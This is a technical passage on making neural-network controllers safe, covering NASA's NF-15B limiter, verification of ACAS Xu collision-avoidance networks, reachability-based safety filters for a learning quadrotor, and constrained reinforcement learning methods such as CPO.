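Two features of the safety system also depended on the damage being simulated. The engineers could set the drift rates separately for each type and size of failure because the pilot selected the failure from a menu. Real damage would have to be diagnosed first, which the project had set out to avoid. In the scheme that Napolitano and colleagues designed, returning to the conventional control laws also switched off the simulated failure, so the backup controller took over a healthy aircraft instead of the damaged one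 it would have to fly after a real failure.

A better external constraint would have limited the loads on the structure directly. The engineers tried to run a model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft as a safety monitor in the flight control processor, but it needed more memory than the processor had. Bomben and colleagues add that the model was not accurate enough, since they had to keep adjusting it after flights, and each adjustment on board would have meant changing and retesting flight software. The floating limiter needs only a few additions and comparisons per axis. Without an on-board load limit, the 2006 flights kept to manoeuvres with a predicted worst case below 70% of the design limit load. Measured loads mostly stayed below that figure but reached 84% on the ailerons.

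### An earlier patent with an adjustable limit

The idea of limiting a neural network's authority over an aircraft predates the project. *Stabilized adaptive neural network based control system*, a US patent from the 1990s, describes a fixed controller that provides basic stability, a neural network that adds corrections, and a limiter that keeps the network from overwhelming the fixed controller. The patent presents this design as a compromise between the performance of adaptive control and the robustness of conventional control.

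The patent's preferred limiter would widen or narrow its bounds according to a confidence value that the network computes for its own output. When the measurements looked unlike the training data, the network would have less influence until it had learned more. This design does not need a list of possible failures, but severe damage produces unfamiliar measurements, so the limiter would tighten when the pilot most needed a large correction. A faulty network that always output a high confidence value would also get the widest bounds, so only the widest setting passes the replacement test. The inventors left the limiter out of their simulated example because the network's commands were small.

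## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proving properties of the network itself

The NF-15B's networks kept changing in flight, so NASA had to bound their commands from outside. If a network stops learning before take-off, engineers can examine its weights and prove what it will output. Researchers who develop such proofs have long used a set of small networks for ACAS Xu as a standard test case.

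ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five *advisories*: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu originally chose its advisories from a table of scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the method. Seven numbers define an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers divided the possible values into a grid of 120 million states. They scored every advisory in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes to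 be avoided. In flight, the computer finds the nearest grid state and picks the advisory with the best score.

The table holds five scores for each of 120 million states, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimate that older certified flight computers could hold a version smaller than 120 MB. Modern computers have plenty of memory, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The reason for using a neural network is that one trained to reproduce the scores needs only 2.4 MB.

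A network that closely reproduces the table's scores can still choose a different advisory, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory ranked first.

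The first network saved memory but took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. This mattered because an encounter can involve up to 30 intruders and require hundreds of evaluations within a second. The team replaced it with 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for every combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs for any given state, and the set was 3% faster than the table.

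In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. If all encounters count equally, those rates amount to 1,451 and 1,472 near mid-air collisions, a difference that chance could explain. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. An earlier set of 45 networks had a near-collision rate about 25% higher than the table's, and the team had to rework the training data to close the gap.

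### How a verifier proves a property

Simulations can test only a finite number of the infinitely many inputs a network accepts. A *verifier* is a program that checks properties such as "for every input in this region, the network never advises 'clear of conflict'". The region is usually a range for each input, such as distances between two given values. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

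The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. In the ACAS Xu networks, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can quickly check over a region. But each unit has two possible states, so the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

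A verifier can often avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output at most 1, so bounding them separately proves only that y ≤ 2. The verifier then splits on the first unit. If it is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so only the second unit contributes and y is again at most 1. The proof needs only these two cases, rather than all four combinations of unit states. If x were instead between 0.2 and 1, the state of both units would be known from the start and no split would be needed.

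No known method avoids the exponential growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof shows that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to make a list of clauses true at the same time, where each clause has the form "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

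1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for each of m clauses and add up the results. The total reaches m only if some choice of inputs solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The result concerns the worst case, though, and the networks engineers actually build may be much easier.

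### Ten properties, in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends a standard method for solving linear problems. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split the problem into cases by that unit's state. Once it had split on about 10% of the units, bounds often determined the state of all the others. Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver, ran out of time on five of them with a four-hour limit.

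The team then checked ten more demanding properties on the ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold (the lowest score wins) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
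| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 for each | All proved | 83 hours |

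Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted it in 36 and timed out on 5. The answers took about ten days of computing. Only properties 2 and 8 were refuted. Property 2 was too strict, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which the team judged acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, where the network's output differed from the table's.

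The size of the input region had a large effect on running time. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a given set of input values could change the advisory. For one set, it took 6 seconds to prove that changing each value by up to 0.01 could not change the advisory, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on the same ten properties, tested in 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved every combination, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. These included property 7, which Reluplex had failed to solve. The best tools calculate bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and split a case only when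 its bounds are too loose.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but parameter counts can overstate the difficulty, since some of the questions about that network concerned a change to a single pixel. In another test, which used image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool answered 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. The organisers had removed questions that simple bounds could settle. Each remaining question was only whether a slight change to one picture could alter its label, which involves a much smaller region of inputs than the ACAS Xu properties do.

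The verifiers can also be wrong. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle invalidate its answers. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and an early prototype had 955. The organisers want tools eventually to produce a proof whenever they claim a property holds.

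### From one advisory to a whole flight

Properties 3 and 4 guarantee that certain networks won't advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They apply to one advisory at a time, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy both properties, and the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. Each advisory determines which of the 45 networks is used next. It also changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input, which changes again if the intruder turns.

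Katz and colleagues left proving the safety of the whole flight to later work. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) said there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Proving that the networks match the table would not guarantee safety either, since the table itself allowed about 1.5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters.

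One way to close the gap is to have the verifier check the motion too. Engineers propose a safe set, and the verifier checks that it contains no failure state and that the controller's commands never lead out of it. Checking one step from every state in the set covers the whole run. The 2026 competition had twelve questions of this kind, in which the designers had merged the controller, the equations of motion and a learned safe set into a single network. Three tools answered all twelve, proving six and refuting six. The systems had two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Unlike proofs about the network alone, these proofs also assume that the equations of motion are right.

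### A network with part of the table as a safety net

Engineers can keep the table for situations where the networks are wrong, instead of proving that the networks are right everywhere. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) combines the networks with a *safety net*, a conventional component that keeps part of the original table and is meant to guarantee safety throughout the system's operating range. Pagetti (2023), summarizing this kind of hybrid, describes the safety net as a backup for cases where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

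The hybrid saves less memory than the networks alone because its safety net keeps part of the table. According to Pagetti, replacing the tables with networks reduces memory from 4 GB to 3 MB. The table that Julian and colleagues describe is about 2.4 GB, so the hybrid would fit into 120 MB if the safety net kept no more than about 5% of the entries. Their first, single network chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of states, which suggests 5% might be enough, but only if the errors are concentrated in a few regions. Covering scattered errors would mean storing many correct entries too.

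The safety net is a separate component that overrules the network, as an external constraint would, but it is tailored to one particular set of networks. The aircraft does not carry the full table, so it can't compare the network's output with the table in flight. Engineers must find the regions where they disagree beforehand. Another set of networks would make errors in other regions, and the same safety net would miss some of them. The hybrid therefore fails the replacement test unless the engineers repeat the comparison.

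*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a different kind of compression, in which the table is stored as a diagram of yes-or-no questions and identical parts are stored only once. This preserves the table's decisions exactly, so there is no approximation error to verify. The method requires an existing table, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

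### A policy that is easy to check by design

For such robots, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, change the network's structure so that one safety property becomes easy to check. Their method applies to a limit of the form h·x ≤ L, where x is the robot's state, h is a list of fixed weights and L is a number. For a robot approaching a wall, h·x could be its position along the corridor and L the position of the wall. Just before the limit, the designer marks out a buffer of width r:

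L − r ≤ h·x ≤ L.

A robot that starts on the safe side has to cross the buffer before it can break the limit. If the policy's commands keep h·x from increasing at every point in the buffer, the robot cannot cross it.

Checking this for an ordinary network would mean working through the ReLU cases again. Bouvier and colleagues avoid that by adding a correction to each layer during training, so that no unit switches between active and inactive inside the buffer. The policy is then *affine* there, meaning that it follows a single formula, π_θ(x) = Dx + e, with a fixed matrix D and vector e.

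If the robot's motion is also affine within the buffer, so is the rate at which h·x changes. An affine function on a region with flat sides takes its largest value at a corner, so it is enough to check that the rate is zero or negative at each corner. For a robot in a corridor 4 m wide, with a buffer covering the last metre before the wall, that means four checks.

Real robots do not move in an exactly affine way, so the check needs a margin. Suppose the true rate differs from an affine approximation by at most ε anywhere in the buffer. If the true rate is at most −2ε at every corner, the approximation is at most −ε at the corners and therefore throughout the buffer, so the true rate is at most zero throughout. Bouvier and colleagues estimate the nonlinearity numerically by running the robot or a simulator, so they do not need its equations of motion, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy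 of that estimate.

The number of corners does not depend on the size of the network, but it grows quickly with the number of state variables. A box-shaped buffer has 2ⁿ corners in n dimensions, which is 128 for the seven joint angles of a robot arm and 16,384 if the state also includes the joint speeds. Engineers do this work before deployment, so on board the policy runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same size, without a filter or an optimisation problem to solve.

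The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The robot's motion is deterministic, and the model used in training matches the real robot.
- There is a single limit, and it is affine.
- Training succeeds. The method forces the policy to be affine in the buffer, but the policy still has to learn to move away from the limit. The designer can check in advance, by solving a linear problem, whether any suitable policy exists.
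- The command affects the rate of change of h·x directly, a condition known as *relative degree 1*.

The last assumption excludes many ordinary robots. A position limit has relative degree 1 if the robot's commands set its velocity, but relative degree 2 if they set its acceleration, because the robot then cannot stop instantly. The braking robot in the first section is controlled through its acceleration, so the method would not cover it. The same team's follow-up, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024), uses the affine region to slow the robot down before it reaches the limit, but still assumes deterministic motion.

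Bouvier and colleagues tested the original method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a seven-joint arm. On the arm, it respected the limit better and collected more reward than the methods they compared it with. They tested the extension on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. None of these experiments shows how well the guarantee holds when sensors are noisy or when a real machine differs from the simulator.

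The main functionality the robot loses to the guarantee is access to the buffer. If h·x cannot increase anywhere in the buffer, a robot that starts outside never enters it, so the corridor robot has to stay a metre from the wall even if it could safely go closer. The designer can make the buffer narrower, but a controller that acts in discrete time steps needs a buffer too wide to cross in a single step.

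Each of these proofs applies to one fixed set of weights. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct the network that failed property 8, but any property already proved for that network would need a new proof for the new weights. The corner check in POLICEd RL has the same limitation, because further training can change D and e even while the layers keep the policy affine. A robot that learned while operating would lose either guarantee at its first update unless it repeated the check before using the new weights.

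## A quadrotor that learns to fly inside a computed safe set

A safety guarantee can still hold after any change to a learner's weights if the proof is about the robot's motion instead of the network. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, gave such a guarantee to a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. They let it learn to control its height in mid-air, starting from a controller that gave no thrust. The guarantee comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method for computing the maximal safe set.

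The model behind the safety analysis was very simple. A separate controller on the vehicle kept it level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the team described only its height z and vertical speed v:

ż = v,  v̇ = k u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(z, v).

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1. The team found the constants k and k₀ by running the rotors with the vehicle standing on a scale. The disturbance d is an acceleration in m/s² representing everything the model leaves out, such as air currents near the floor. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

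### A game against the worst disturbance

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, with a negative sign beyond them. What matters for safety is the smallest value of l during the whole flight. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats this as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance, within a bound D(x), to make it as small as possible. The *value function* is the outcome when both play perfectly:

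V(x) = min_β max_u min_{t≥0} l(x(t)),

where β is the opponent's strategy. The opponent may react to the present thrust but cannot foresee later thrust. If V(x) = 0.3, the quadrotor can stay at least 30 cm from the floor and ceiling forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. The safe set is every state where V(x) ≥ 0. From any other state, the worst disturbance can force a collision.

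Near the floor, we can work out V by hand. Suppose that full thrust gives a net upward acceleration a and that the disturbance never exceeds D. If we ignore the ceiling, a falling quadrotor has

V = z − v²/(2(a − D)),

which is its height minus its stopping distance, much as for the robot driving at a wall. With a = 5 m/s² and D = 1.5 m/s², it may fall at up to 2.65 m/s when it is 1 m above the floor. Reducing D to 0.5 m/s² raises this limit to 3 m/s. If D reached 5 m/s², full thrust could no longer be relied on to stop a fall.

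Most robots have no such formula, so a computer has to calculate V on a grid of states. It solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which for an unlimited time horizon reads

min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) } = 0,

where f is the rate of change of the state. The second term is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. The equation requires both terms to be at least zero and one of them to equal zero. Either the robot is at its closest approach now, so V equals the present margin, or the closest approach is still to come and perfect play keeps V constant until then.

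Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral thesis, describes the usual way to solve it. The computer starts with V = l at every grid point and then repeats the update

V(x) ← min{ l(x), V(x) + Δt · max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) }

until the values stop changing. Each repetition looks a time Δt further ahead. Negative values therefore spread from the floor to states above it in which the quadrotor is falling too fast to stop.

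The filter then follows the *least-restrictive rule*, which is the replacing filter from the first section with V as its monitor. It passes the learner's command while V(x) > 0. Otherwise it substitutes the safe command, the one that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, that means full thrust. Inside the safe set, the learner can do anything, including things that would be disastrous if continued. Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest correction because it leaves more room for error in the model, though projecting the learner's command onto the nearest safe one would also have satisfied the theory.

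The proof holds for any learner because the state changes continuously, so the robot can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, where the filter is in control. But it assumes that the filter has access to the full state, that it takes over the instant V reaches zero, and that the true disturbance lies within D(x).

### Learning the size of the disturbance

Choosing D is the same compromise as choosing the braking deceleration for the robot driving at a wall, except that too wide a bound can leave no safe set at all. Fisac and colleagues let the robot estimate the bound in flight. Subtracting the acceleration that the model predicts from the measured acceleration gives a sample of d at the current state. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy samples, turns these samples into a best estimate d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for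 every state. The standard deviation is generally smaller where the robot has collected more data. The new bound is

D(x) = [ d̄(x) − 1.96 σ(x), d̄(x) + 1.96 σ(x) ],

which should contain the true disturbance with 95% probability. The computer then recalculates V. This filter learns too, but about the forces on the vehicle, so engineers can replace the flight policy without invalidating what the filter has learned.

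Like the per-step probabilities of Level II, the 95% figure applies to one state at a time, not a whole flight. It also depends on the Gaussian process describing the disturbance well, which is doubtful with only a few seconds of data.

Recalculating V can take seconds or minutes, and the robot may meet something unexpected in the meantime. The filter therefore keeps updating its estimate of d and computes λ(x), the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the bound used for V. Right after a recalculation, λ is 95%. If new measurements moved the best estimate to the edge of the bound without changing the standard deviation, λ would fall to about 50%. Once λ drops below a threshold the designer chose, the filter takes over, even if the robot is deep inside the safe set.

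An early takeover can preserve a guarantee when the bound is partly wrong. The safe command keeps V from falling wherever the disturbance is within its bound, so under that command the robot cannot cross a contour of V along which the bound is correct. The outer edge of the safe set is the contour where V is zero, and the guarantee holds if the bound is correct along at least one contour between the robot's present value of V and zero. If the filter waited until V reached zero, only the outermost contour would be left, and the bound might be wrong there.

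Fisac and colleagues also derived a stricter check, which estimates the probability that such a contour exists. It requires the joint probability that the bound holds at many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time. The flights instead used the weaker check based on λ, which establishes only that, with probability at least λ, V will not fall at the current state under the safe command.

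### Learning from free fall

The learner used a *policy-gradient* method, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to increase reward. The policy was a weighted sum of features such as errors in height and speed. A motion-capture system measured the vehicle's state, and a laptop ran the learning and safety programs and sent commands wirelessly.

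In one experiment, the team set all the policy's weights to zero and started the quadrotor in mid-air. The target height alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². With zero weights, the policy commanded no thrust, so the quadrotor fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor.

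For a while after that, control switched rapidly between the policy and the filter. This slowed learning, because data recorded while the filter is in control contain little information about what the policy's own commands would have done. After about 40 seconds, the policy managed to climb towards its target and keep control for longer. By 60 seconds, it was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during fast descents. The quadrotor never crashed.

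Another flight tested the learned bound. The team started with hand-tuned weights and the same ±1.5 m/s² bound. After 10 seconds of data, the computer began calculating a new bound and safe set, which took about 2 seconds. The new bound was too narrow, so the new safe set included unsafe states. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound. λ fell, and the filter repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from following the target down to the floor. A second recalculation, using 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size. The quadrotor went back to following its target, and the filter no longer intervened for lack of confidence.

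The check on λ therefore made up for a mistake in the filter's learning. It kept the quadrotor from doing the low part of its task for several seconds, but it led to a final safe set that allowed flight outside the original one.

### The fan

The last experiment used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more. The team set a bound of ±2 m/s², well above the model's normal error, and turned off recalculation of the safe set. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so the wind was strongest near the floor. The on-board controller used some of the thrust to hold the vehicle in place against the wind, and this appeared in the two-variable model as an unexplained vertical force.

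The quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly without the check on λ, even though the least-restrictive rule was active. When the check was added, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor, took over, and kept the quadrotor out of the windy region for the rest of the flight.

The comparison shows how much the guarantee depends on the bound. It is weaker evidence that the check works, because the team tested it against only one fan in one position. Their theory also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the robot's state, but switching on a fan changes the disturbance at the same height and speed, so the check worked here outside the conditions of the proof. The check also kept the quadrotor out of the lower part of its path, and the quadrotor could not regain that part by learning about the wind because recalculation was off.

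*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) notes that the earlier work had recalculated safe sets in flight only when disturbances were minimal. Its method updates the existing safe set as data arrive, instead of starting from scratch, and uses a wider 99.7% bound. In a simulation of a Crazyflie, another small quadrotor, measurement noise sometimes made the safe set contract when the disturbance had not changed.

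### The size of the table

Once the computer has found V and the safe commands, it stores them as tables, and the filter only has to look up the current state. This takes the same short time however long the original calculation took. The difficulty is the size of the table. With 100 grid points per state variable and 4 bytes per value, a table of V needs:

| State variables | Values in the table | Memory |
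|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

A quadrotor that can move and tilt in every direction has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Its table would take 4 trillion terabytes. A coarser grid, with 30 points per variable, would shrink the six-variable table to 2.9 GB but make the boundary of the safe set less accurate. The ACAS Xu table fits seven variables into 120 million states, equivalent to only about 14 values per variable.

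Derajić puts the practical limit for grid methods at five or six state variables, and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes to compute. Fisac and colleagues stayed far below that limit by leaving sideways motion to another controller and treating its side effects as disturbance. This made the table tiny, but the safety model could not represent a sideways wind.

A table is also valid only for the obstacles used to compute it. A floor and a ceiling do not move, but a delivery robot in a corridor would need a new table whenever its sensors detected a new obstacle.

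### A network in place of the table

Derajić's thesis replaces the table with a neural network that works for obstacles that were not in its training data. A conventional solver calculates V offline for thousands of example scenes, and the network learns to reproduce the results. On the robot, a large network processes each new map of the surroundings once and outputs the weights of a much smaller network. The smaller network then estimates V for any state the controller needs to evaluate.

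For scenes with moving obstacles, calculating 40,000 training examples took about 20 hours on two graphics processors, or 3.6 seconds of processor time each. On a wheeled delivery robot, the large network took about 4.5 milliseconds to process each scene. The robot used the network's output in a *predictive controller*, which plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The controller made a new one-second plan 20 times a second, and the learned safe set restricted where each plan could end so that the robot would not finish in a state where a collision was unavoidable.

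Derajić also built projecting safety filters, which limit how fast V may fall (the *control barrier function* approach). A filter corrects one command instead of optimising a whole plan, so it can run hundreds of times a second. It needs V only near the robot's current position, which let Derajić reduce the amount of training for one filter by roughly a factor of ten.

These methods still rely on a grid solver for their training examples. For many robots, the best evasive command at any moment is an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering. To get past the solver's limit, Derajić searched through sequences of these commands from scattered states instead of filling in a grid, and used the results to train safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables. The search covers a limited time and does not try every sequence, so some of the training values are wrong.

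Using a network instead of a table gives up the proof. A table also has errors, from the grid spacing and the solver, but its values come from solving the equation at every grid point. A network can be accurate at every state engineers test and still be wrong between them. Near the edge of the safe set, a small error can change the sign of V and make an unsafe state look safe. The filter also uses the slope of V to choose its correction, and the slope can be wrong even where the value is accurate.

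Derajić recovers one guarantee through the structure of the network. The robot can calculate its distance c(x) to the obstacles on its map directly, and V can never exceed this distance. The network therefore learns only the difference:

V̂(x) = c(x) − r̂(x), with r̂(x) ≥ 0.

Because r̂ cannot be negative, V̂ is negative wherever the robot would overlap a mapped obstacle, however badly the network has learned. But r̂ also has to account for braking. If the robot is 1 m from a wall and needs 1.2 m to stop, the true value is −0.2. If the network estimates the stopping distance at 0.8 m instead, V̂ is +0.2 and the filter treats the state as safe.

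Restoring the full guarantee would require a new proof about the learned function. The verification competition described in the previous section included learned safe sets, but only for systems with two to six state variables. In Derajić's design, each new map also produces a new small network, so a proof for one map would not cover the next. A new map can suddenly shrink the safe set and leave the robot outside it, so the robot's sensors must detect obstacles while it can still avoid them. If the filter finds no command that meets its safety condition, it relaxes the condition at a penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies.

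The learned filter still passes the replacement test in one respect, since engineers can put any controller in front of it, but they now have to rely partly on testing to establish whether it keeps that controller safe. On the delivery robot, Derajić's predictive controller avoided pedestrians crossing its path in all ten trials, while a version that considered only distances to obstacles succeeded in four of ten. Even with no failures in ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%.

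## A simulated car: limits in the training objective against a filter on the actions

The quadrotor's filter did not change the flight policy's training objective. The more common approach in reinforcement learning is to include the limit in that objective, so that the policy learns to stay within it. Researchers have compared the two approaches directly, mostly on simple simulated robots, where collisions do no damage.

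### A budget for the average cost

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the robot receives two scores at every step t. One is a reward r_t for progress on its task. The other is a cost c_t for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over the runs that policy π could produce, and d is the cost budget. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less.

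Because the budget applies to an average, it permits rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which earns 10 points and never leads to a crash, or a short one, which earns 12 points on average but ends in a crash on 2% of runs. A crash has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 and there is no discounting. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, it earns 10 + 2q points on average at an expected cost of 0.02q. The best policy within the budget has q = 0.5, which earns 11 points on average and crashes on 1% of runs. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would crash about once a day. Further training would not remove the crashes, because this policy is the correct solution to the problem as stated.

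Real budgets can be much looser. In a master's thesis, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Sauer (2025) ended each run at the first violation and assigned it a cost of 1, so the budget equalled the permitted probability of a violation per run. The budget for the navigation tasks was 0.394, so a policy could break the safety rules on 39% of its runs and still satisfy the constraint.

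Setting d to zero would rule out crashes if the training algorithm could solve the problem exactly. In practice, it estimates J_C from a limited number of runs. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs will show no crashes in 99% of batches of 100 runs, and the algorithm will then estimate J_C as zero.

### Lagrange multipliers and CPO

The usual way to enforce the budget is to charge the policy a price for cost. The policy maximises

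J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d),

where the price ν is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

ν ← max{0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d)}.

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by α.

The delivery robot shows why the penalty has to change. At a fixed penalty of 99 per crash, the short route is worth 12 − 0.02 × 99 = 10.02 points, so the robot always takes it and exceeds the budget. At 101, it always takes the long route. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found similar sensitivity in *Constrained Policy Optimization* when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot broke the safety constraint by a wide margin with a penalty coefficient of 1, while with a coefficient of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

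An adjustable penalty avoids this guesswork, but it reacts late. In the same task, the robot roughly stayed within its safety limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training. Its violations then jumped, because the penalty had been low while the robot was too clumsy to leave the safe zone. Starting with a high penalty prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. Only the final policy, after the penalty has settled, should be within the limit.

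Achiam and colleagues designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep the policy close to its budget throughout training. From runs of the current policy π_k, CPO estimates the *advantage* A(s, a), which measures how much more reward command a earns in state s than the policy's usual behaviour. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. The new policy is the one that maximises the average advantage subject to

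J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. That prediction is reliable only for similar policies, so the second condition limits D, a measure of how much the command probabilities change. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 1,400ε. If a step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07.

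The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with an approximation that takes less computation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists the limited number of sampled runs and the simplified equations among the algorithm's sources of error. In tests on simulated robots, CPO nevertheless kept the average cost near its limit and controlled it more consistently than the adjustable penalty did. Newer methods, such as *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), are designed to approach the limit without oscillating around it, but they still limit only the average cost.

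All of these methods produce internal constraints at Level I. They add no onboard computation, because the finished robot runs only its policy network.

### The separation theorem

A filter can forbid crashes outright, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that it can do so without making the policy worse at its task, contrary to what many researchers have suspected. They prove that, with an ideal filter, a policy can ignore safety during training and still become as good as any safe policy can be.

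Their proof starts from the maximal safe set, Ω*. In a state s inside it, a command is safe if every possible next state also lies in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe command, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The policy trains with this filter in place, as part of the robot's environment. The theorem states that the robot never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. It also states that an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems converges on the filtered one, and that a policy within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered problem is within ε of the best safe policy when run through the same filter.

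The first claim holds at every step because the robot starts in Ω* and the filter allows only commands that keep it there. For the second, Oh and colleagues observe that the filtered problem is still an ordinary one with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply if their usual conditions hold, including enough exploration.

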